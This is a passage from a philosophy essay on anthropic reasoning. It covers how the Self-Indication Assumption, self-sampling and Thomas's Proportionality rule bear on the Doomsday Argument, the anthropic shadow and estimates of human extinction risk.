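The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) also favours large populations, but because it treats a person's own existence as evidence that many observers exist. Dieks first discussed it in 1992, and Olum explains how it cancels the Doomsday Argument. We multiply the initial probability of each outcome by the number of people it contains, because a larger population gives each of us more chances to exist. We then multiply by the probability of having a particular birth rank, which is 1 divided by that number. The two factors cancel, leaving the initial probability unchanged. In Thomas's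 example, learning that you exist shifts the odds a million to one towards late doom, and learning that you are the 70 billionth person shifts them back.

Ćirković agrees in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* that the cancellation is exact, but he regards SIA as an *ad hoc* device for avoiding Doomsday and notes that Dieks himself had strong reservations about it. SIA needs an independent reason to think that existence is evidence of just the right strength. Bartha and Hitchcock offered what they called a "just-so story", in which the people who exist are randomly selected from a stock of possible people. Any given possible person is then a million times more likely to exist under late doom than under early doom.

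Thomas objects that this story does not help with Sleeping Beauty, who is unsure what day it is, not whether she was selected. He also thinks it confuses what could have happened with what a person can rule out. Even if Suzy could easily have failed to exist, it may be *a priori* for her that she exists, in which case she learns nothing from the fact that she exists. Similarly, she was certain that Topper would come up, although that side of the coin had a 1/2 chance of landing face down.

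Most replies from defenders of SIA address a different claim from the one Thomas needs. Olum compares two experiments in which a coin toss determines whether ten or a thousand subjects take part. In the first, the experimenter draws all the subjects at random from a large pool. In the second, she guarantees you a place. Olum argues that existence is like the first experiment, because not everyone can have had a guaranteed place. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) adds that even someone who thinks that everything happens necessarily should suspect a poker player who gets ten royal flushes in a row. These are good replies to the claim that a person exists *necessarily*. Thomas needs only the claim that a person can be certain of her own existence without evidence, which can be true of everyone at once.

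Another case in the same paper is closer to Thomas's point. There are a vast number of eggs, and either all of them will hatch into people or only a few million will. If the people inside had a few seconds to think before hatching, those who hatched would clearly have evidence that all the eggs did. The paper argues that it cannot matter whether they had those few seconds. But Thomas can answer that it does matter, because someone who thinks before hatching can wonder whether she will hatch, whereas nobody has ever been able to wonder whether she would come to exist.

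Olum has another argument, which supports Thomas as much as it supports SIA. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads. If that smaller number is zero, anyone who exists can be certain of tails. Under self-sampling, if the number is one or more, someone who knows only this set-up should have credence 1/2 in heads. Her credence in heads therefore jumps from 0 to 1/2 when the number goes from zero to one. Under SIA and Proportionality, it rises smoothly from 0 as the number grows.

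### Where to follow the chances

Dogramaci and colleagues compare these views by distinguishing between following the chances in the ur-prior, before any evidence, and following the chance of a future event once a person knows when she is. Self-sampling can do the first but not the second. In their example, Beauty sees red on Sunday and green on any later day when she wakes. Self-sampling splits the 1/2 chance of each outcome equally among its centres. If the coin lands heads, there are two centres, Sunday and Monday, and each gets 1/4. If it lands tails, there are three, and each gets 1/6. On Sunday, her credence in heads is therefore 1/4 divided by 5/12, or 3/5, even though the coin has not been tossed and she knows that it is fair.

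To follow the chances at both stages, they use a device from *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2021). Each world has a "null centre", which stands for the possibility that the world is actual and one does not exist in it. Each real centre gets 1/N of its world's probability, where N is the largest population in any world, and the null centre gets the rest. In the example above, N is 3 and heads and tails each have probability 1/2 in the ur-prior, so each real centre gets 1/6 and the null centre of the heads world gets the remaining 1/6. On Sunday, Beauty rules out the null centre and the later days, and her credence in heads is still 1/2.

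The draft also describes a view that has no null centres and gives worlds more initial credence the more people they contain. On this view, credences match the chances for future events but not in the ur-prior. Dogramaci and colleagues do not discuss Thomas, but his position appears to be of this kind, since it has no null centres and gives up deference to chance in complete self-locating ignorance. The table applies the three views to his Doomsday example.

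| Credence in late doom | Knowing only the chances | Knowing also that she exists | Knowing her birth rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/2 | about 0.000001 |
| Self-indication with a null centre | 1/2 | about 0.999999 | 1/2 |
| Thomas | about 0.999999 | about 0.999999 | 1/2 |

The last two views differ only in a state that nobody has ever been in, and Dogramaci and colleagues allow that the choice between them may be a matter of notation. The difference also affects the claim in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* that only SIA avoids the Doomsday Argument. That claim is false if SIA means that one's existence is evidence, since Thomas avoids the argument without claiming that it is, but more plausible if SIA means only that people who know nothing about their place should favour large populations.

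Thomas's version has one technical advantage, which is that it does not require a largest possible population. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that for existence to cancel the Doomsday shift in every case, the probability of existing must rise in proportion to the population. Because no probability can exceed 1, the null centre can meet this condition only if there is a largest possible population. Proportionality requires only that the expected population be finite. Dorr and Arntzenius therefore think that anyone who wants to cancel the shift in every case should build the preference for large populations into the prior. They do not want this result themselves, and consider such a preference "quite crazy" as a general guide to the size of the universe's population.

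### Duplicates and the presumptuous philosopher

Thomas admits that ordinary evidence may not be fully self-locating, because the universe may be so large that it contains duplicates of us and our surroundings. He imagines a version of Doomsday in which the 100 quadrillion people under late doom are a million widely separated copies of the 100 billion who would exist under early doom. Someone who knows everything telescopes can reveal still has evidence that fits a million people under late doom and one under early doom. Weighting implies that her credence in late doom should be about 0.999999.

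Thomas accepts this. He adds that it does not affect ordinary coin tosses, because the expected number of one's duplicates does not normally depend on them. But that number might depend on whether humanity survives, so the exception applies to the case the rule was meant to settle. The result is less strange if the copies live one after another. She is then confident because she might belong to a later group, for whom the danger has already passed. If she learned that she was in the first group, her credence would return to 1/2.

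The result resembles Bostrom's main objection to SIA, the case of the presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's (2006) version, from *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts about ten intelligent species and the other ten trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the second theory is a trillion times more probable. No experiment could realistically change her mind, since the chance of fraud or error is far greater than one in a trillion.

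Thomas's rule covers known chances and not rival theories, but within that limit it has similar consequences even without duplicates. Suppose a fair coin toss long ago determined whether the universe would have a thousand planets or a trillion, and each planet has the same tiny chance of producing someone with exactly Suzy's evidence. The expected number of such people is a billion times greater with a trillion planets, so Proportionality makes Suzy almost certain that there are a trillion. Neal reaches results of this kind by conditioning only on the existence of *someone* with one's exact memories, which is more likely if there are more planets. He thinks these results are correct when theories differ in how densely observers are spread, but that we can draw no clear conclusion when theories differ in the size of the universe.

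Others accept the philosopher's conclusion or soften it. Olum suggests that a theory's initial probability might fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, just as a stranger who borrows a dollar becomes less credible the more he promises to repay tomorrow. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that SIA makes people confident only about *past* events that led to many observers, and that we often infer unlikely past events from their effects. It adds that self-sampling can be just as presumptuous. If archaeologists found evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans, a self-sampler would have to reject it, because it would place her surprisingly late in history. These replies make the conclusion easier to accept for Suzy's coin, where known chances determine the initial probabilities, than for cosmological theories, where nothing comparable does.

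### Should all centres count equally?

The treatment of duplicates assumes that every centre compatible with a person's evidence counts equally. Boltzmann brains challenge this assumption. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the distant future will contain enormous numbers of them. Dorr and Arntzenius can treat our orderly experience as strong evidence against the brains, because nearly all of them would have chaotic experiences. Under Proportionality, our orderly experience is no longer evidence against them, because only observers with experiences like ours count, and there are at least as many of those if the brains exist.

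The result would be worse if the brains with our evidence outnumbered the ordinary people who have it. Dogramaci and colleagues observe that someone who treats centres equally would then have to either reject the science that predicts the brains or conclude that she is deluded. Proportionality makes the prediction harder to reject, because it gives extra credence to the outcome on which more centres have her evidence.

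Giving less credence to deluded centres also has drawbacks. Suppose a woman with her eyes closed knows that the wall in front of her will look red, and thinks there is a tiny chance that trick lighting will be the cause. If deluded centres count for less, her credence in trick lighting will fall when she opens her eyes. She can predict this, so she plans to become more confident that the lighting is normal by looking at a wall that would look red either way. Unlike Sleeping Beauty's changes, this one involves no memory loss.

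Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, rejects both equality and bias, arguing that rationality never requires a particular division of credence among subjectively identical observers in a single world. We can justify a credence of 1/2 in heads by examining how the coin is tossed, but no process assigns a person to one observer rather than another. Betting doesn't settle the matter either. If all the duplicates bet to maximise their total winnings, they are only acting on a decision to care about each of them equally, and someone might reasonably care less about Boltzmann brains because they won't survive to spend the money.

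These points count against indifference more than against Thomas, who relies on the chance of the coin. But Adlam also criticises an argument of Elga's that has the same structure as Thomas's. Elga imagines a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and a man called Al and his duplicate who both wake after the toss. He asks what one of them should believe on learning that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga answers that his credence in heads should be 10%, and uses this to work out what each should have believed before. Adlam accepts the 10% but denies that it fixes the earlier credences, because a conditional credence about one's place in the world need not equal the credence one should have after learning the condition.

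This amounts to denying that people must update by conditioning in such cases, which is a serious drawback, and Adlam favours the double halfer's answer to Sleeping Beauty. If Adlam is right, Thomas can no longer derive Proportionality, Uniformity and Weighting, because their proof depends on this step. He can still keep his verdict on Doomsday, because it follows directly from PP once the person knows her birth rank.

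## What follows for estimates of extinction risk?

If we know the chance that humanity will die out early, then under the Principal Principle our credence should equal that chance, and our birth rank gives us no reason to raise it. Learning our exact rank would hardly matter either, since we already know roughly where we stand in history.

In practice, nobody knows the chance of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised 2026) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean probability of 5% to human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, while the philosopher Toby Ord put extinction at about one in six. PP fixes a person's credence in extinction given each hypothesis about the chance, but not how she should divide her credence between those hypotheses, which her birth rank might still affect.

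### When the chance is uncertain

The following example uses Thomas's populations of 100 billion under early doom and 100 quadrillion under late doom, but is not his. A woman knows that the chance of early doom is either 10% or 90%. Suppose she finds these hypotheses equally credible given her ordinary evidence, which includes the fact that she is the 70 billionth person. Her credence in early doom is then the average of the two chances, 50%.

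Suppose instead that she finds the hypotheses equally credible in complete self-locating ignorance, when she knows only that she is one of the people who ever live. The expected population is about 90 quadrillion if the chance of early doom is 10%, and about 10 quadrillion if it is 90%. There is exactly one 70 billionth person either way. By Proportionality, she is therefore nine times as likely to be that person on the 90% hypothesis, and learning her rank changes the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of that hypothesis. Her credence in early doom becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

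| When the two hypotheses are equally credible | Odds of 90% against 10%, before learning her rank | Odds after learning her rank | Final credence in early doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given ordinary self-locating evidence | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| In complete self-locating ignorance | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 82% |

Both rows satisfy PP, so the rule cannot choose between them. Even the higher figure is far below the standard Doomsday Argument's 99.9999%.

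### Carter's formulation

The calculation that Randall McCutcheon attributes to Carter in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* works like the lower row of the table, but allows every chance from 0 to 1. McCutcheon assumes a total of 200 billion people if doom comes early and 200 trillion if it comes late. Learning that one is among the first 200 billion then multiplies one's credence in a theory that gives early doom a chance of x by a factor proportional to 1/(1000 − 999x). The factor for a 90% chance is again about nine times the factor for a 10% chance. The final credence in early doom is a weighted average of the possible chances, so it stays within their range.

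The estimated risk of extinction can still be very high. In all of McCutcheon's examples the average chance is 50% at the start, but the final credence is 66% if the initial credences favor chances near the middle, and 95% or 97% if they favor chances near 0 and 1. McCutcheon suspects that Carter would have preferred a distribution that favors the extremes. In a discussion of how long intelligent life takes to evolve, Carter set aside the intermediate case as much less plausible than the extremes.

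Leslie also came to distinguish known from unknown chances. He imagined that you find yourself in a small room, and that God has thrown two dice to decide whether to fill a second room with ninety thousand times as many people. Only a double six leaves the second room empty. Leslie accepted that if you know the dice are fair and truly indeterministic, being in the small room leaves the probability of a double six at 1 in 36. But if you suspect the dice are loaded, he thought, being there should make you more confident of a double six. He thought our real situation is like the second case, because we have no exact probability for humanity's survival.

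Cosmologists have a version of this argument in which the unknown is how often civilisations end early. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, 2006) concludes that our early position gives no special information about our own civilisation but suggests that nearly all civilisations are short-lived. *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) accepts this only as an update between theories about how often civilisations end early. Again, how pessimistic this should make us depends on our initial credences, and *Universal Doomsday* (2013) finds that many reasonable ones lead to only mild pessimism.

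### What we mean by "equally likely"

Thomas briefly discusses unknown chances in the section "Beyond Chance". Alongside the ur-prior Cr, he defines a function Cr₀, which measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis for someone who knows her place in the world. For neutral H and E, Cr₀(H | E) = p if Cr(H | E and "I am G") = p for every merely self-locating hypothesis "I am G".

Thomas suggests that our ordinary judgements of likelihood express Cr₀, because we take our location for granted when we make them. For example, some philosophers try to judge what is likely *a priori* by imagining an angel in heaven who knows where he is but has not yet looked to see how the universe is going. If "equally likely" expresses Cr₀, the woman's credence in early doom is 50%.

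This account of real risk estimates is persuasive. Nobody estimates the chance of nuclear war while wondering whether they live before or after the invention of nuclear weapons. If a forecaster reached an estimate in the usual way and then raised it because of her birth rank, she would be correcting a judgement that she had already made from her own place in history.

It doesn't show that the other starting point is irrational. Someone who found the two chances equally credible in complete ignorance would break none of Thomas's rules by ending at 82%. Thomas grants that a Doomsday Argument succeeds from such a starting point, but finds this uninteresting unless we have a reasonable idea of what is likely in that exotic state.

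His answer also has the drawback that someone who gives the two chances equal credence once she knows her place must have favoured the 10% hypothesis by nine to one beforehand, because it predicts more people. Thomas extends Proportionality to rival theories in the same way, so a person whose evidence fits many more people on one theory than on another should favour that theory, as the presumptuous philosopher does. Carter's method avoids this because it never counts a larger population in a theory's favour, but for the same reason it lets birth rank count against theories that predict more people. Choosing between 50% and 82% therefore means deciding which of these consequences is easier to accept.

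### A forecast of 0.2% a year

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, turns uncertainty about the chances into a numerical forecast. He compares civilisations to urns and people to balls, numbered within each urn in the order they went in. Someone pours all the balls together and draws one numbered r, and we want to know how many balls, N, its urn held. An urn's probability of having supplied the ball is proportional to N, but a ball drawn from that urn has only a 1 in N probability of being number r, so the two factors cancel. If we know how urn sizes are distributed, the draw therefore only rules out urns with fewer than r balls. This agrees with deference to chance, since a known 1/2 chance of early doom would remain 1/2.

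The pessimism comes from not knowing the distribution. Simpson divides the initial credence in each possible distribution by that distribution's mean urn size, because balls numbered r are rarer where urns are larger. In the example above, the same step favours the 90% hypothesis by nine to one.

Simpson assumes that the sizes of civilisations follow a power law with unknown parameters, and that about 100 billion people have been born so far. The probability that the total number of people ever born will exceed N is then roughly 100 billion divided by N, so there is about a 50% chance that at least another 100 billion people will be born. At 140 million births a year, that would take about 700 years. He puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 13%, and the risk over the century at about 0.2% a year.

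Without the division by mean size, the probability density for N would fall off as 1/N rather than 1/N², and there would be no forecast until someone set an upper limit on N. With a limit of 100 quadrillion, the risk by 2100 would be about 1%. The 0.2% figure therefore depends on applying the initial credences before we take account of our place in history, the assumption Thomas rejects.

Simpson claims that SIA does not affect his result, because a universe can contain a given number of observers in either a few large civilisations or many small ones. That is true only if theories with larger civilisations also predict correspondingly fewer of them. If every theory predicts the same number of civilisations, SIA multiplies the credence in each theory by the mean civilisation size it predicts, which cancels Simpson's division. *Universal Doomsday* finds a complete cancellation of this kind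 for people who reason as if they were drawn at random from all possible observers.

### Does our survival bias the record?

We can estimate the chance of natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes from the geological record. But nobody could find evidence of a catastrophe that permanently ended life on their own planet. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that we therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes occur. Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, similarly deny that the Earth's long survival shows such catastrophes are rare.

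Thomas (2024) rejects this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In his model, there is an unknown chance P of a supervolcanic eruption before each generation, and each eruption has a known chance of ending all life. Jack belongs to a late generation and counts the eruptions so far. Thomas argues that Jack should be confident that P is close to the observed frequency, just as if he were estimating the bias of a coin.

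Thomas moves from the coin to the volcano by changing one feature at a time. Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate its bias, while his dog has a fixed chance of barking at each head. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the bias, because its probability depends only on how many heads there were. Jill lives safely on Mars and studies the eruptions on Earth. Unlike Jacob's coin tosses, the eruptions affect how many people ever exist, so a self-sampler might treat her case differently. Thomas relies here on deference to chance. Jill knows her place in the world, so if she knew P, her credence in an eruption should equal it, like Jacob's credence in heads. Finally, Jack can share all of Jill's evidence except that he is Jack and she is Jill. Their shared evidence leaves open just these two centres whatever the value of P, so finding out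 which of them he is gives Jack no reason to revise his estimate.

Ćirković and his co-authors give an example in which the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the observed frequency. Each generation has a 1/2 chance of being preceded by an eruption, and life has a 1/10 chance of surviving each eruption. In histories where life survives, eruptions precede only about 1 in 11 generations. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but denies that someone who observes a frequency of 1/11 should infer a chance of 1/2. Life has about an 18% chance of lasting 20 generations if the chance of an eruption is 1/11, but only about 6 in a million if it is 1/2. Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower value, and this evidence cancels the apparent bias.

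Thomas finds a similar mistake in an estimate of the natural extinction rate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019). Humanity's 200,000 years of survival would be a million times more likely if the annual risk were 1 in 100 million than if it were 7 in 100,000. They worried that this evidence might be worthless, because any species may need a long past before it can study its own history. Thomas replies that we discovered this need empirically, and that the fact that we met it is evidence that the risk is low.

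In the comments on Rose's (2024) forum post about the paper, Scott Alexander asked whether Thomas was simply applying SIA. A commenter called Trammell showed that Thomas need not be. Suppose a world lasts at most two periods, and the risk of extinction after the first is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. Under both SIA and self-sampling, someone alive in the second period should lower her credence in the higher risk from 1/2 to 5/14, or about 0.357. Lukas Finnveden replied that the two principles give different answers if there is a second planet, where self-sampling gives 0.385. Trammell attributed the difference to the Doomsday Argument, which makes self-samplers more pessimistic from the start, rather than to any failure to learn from survival. We can therefore reject the anthropic shadow in the simplest case without Thomas's rule for deferring to chance, but we need something like that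 rule to remove the remaining Doomsday effect.

Will Howard objected in the same discussion that survivors of a deadly lottery always see a clean record, however dangerous the lottery is, and so will take foolish risks. He withdrew the objection after simulating such a game. Survivors of safe lotteries outnumber survivors of dangerous ones by exactly the factor calculated from Bayes' rule.

### Doomsday from our importance

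Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, agrees that birth rank is no reason to expect early extinction, but thinks our apparent importance may be. We seem to live in what Carl Sagan called "the time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet secured its future by spreading to other planets. Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference she could make to the total value of history. By this measure, people who can change the risk of extinction even slightly are extremely important.

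He supposes that 10 billion people have this level of importance, and that 100 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out soon and 100 trillion if it doesn't. Under self-sampling, a person is a thousand times more likely to be among the important ones if the total is 100 billion. An initial credence of 5% in early extinction therefore rises to about 98.1%.

Mogensen argues that SIA cannot cancel this shift because it has already cancelled another. Each of us knows "I am here now", and exactly one person is here now whether humanity survives or not. Under self-sampling, this evidence favours the smaller total by a thousand to one, which cancels SIA's shift toward the larger one. "I am here now" also implies that we were born before anyone who exists only if humanity survives, so learning our birth rank does not change the probabilities further. But it does not imply that we are important,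 so learning that we are important still does.

Thomas does not discuss this argument in either paper, but Proportionality blocks it when the chances are known. The expected number of important people is 10 billion on either outcome, so someone who knows only that she is important has a credence in early extinction equal to its chance. If the chance is 5%, her credence is 5%, and it stays 5% when she learns which of the 10 billion she is.

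Mogensen gets a different answer because he treats "I am here now" as evidence. On Thomas's account it is true at every centre, so it rules out nothing and cannot cancel the effect of SIA. If "here now" instead means a particular place in history, such as the Earth during the time of perils, it does rule out centres, but on Mogensen's assumptions it also implies that we are important. Mogensen rightly insists that knowing a place as "here now" differs from knowing it under such a description, but his argument works only if the phrase is informative enough to cancel SIA without revealing our importance.

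When we don't know the chances, our importance can still matter as ordinary evidence, since a time of perils is a time of high risk. Mogensen's further presumption, that each of us is very unlikely to be among the most important people ever, is harder to assess. It is natural if we imagine ourselves as random draws from history, but much less so if we start from what we know about our own century. Mogensen himself leans towards a different response: becoming much less confident that we can affect humanity's long-run future. We would then not be unusually important, and the argument would no longer apply, but he is unsure whether reducing extinction risk would still be a high priority.
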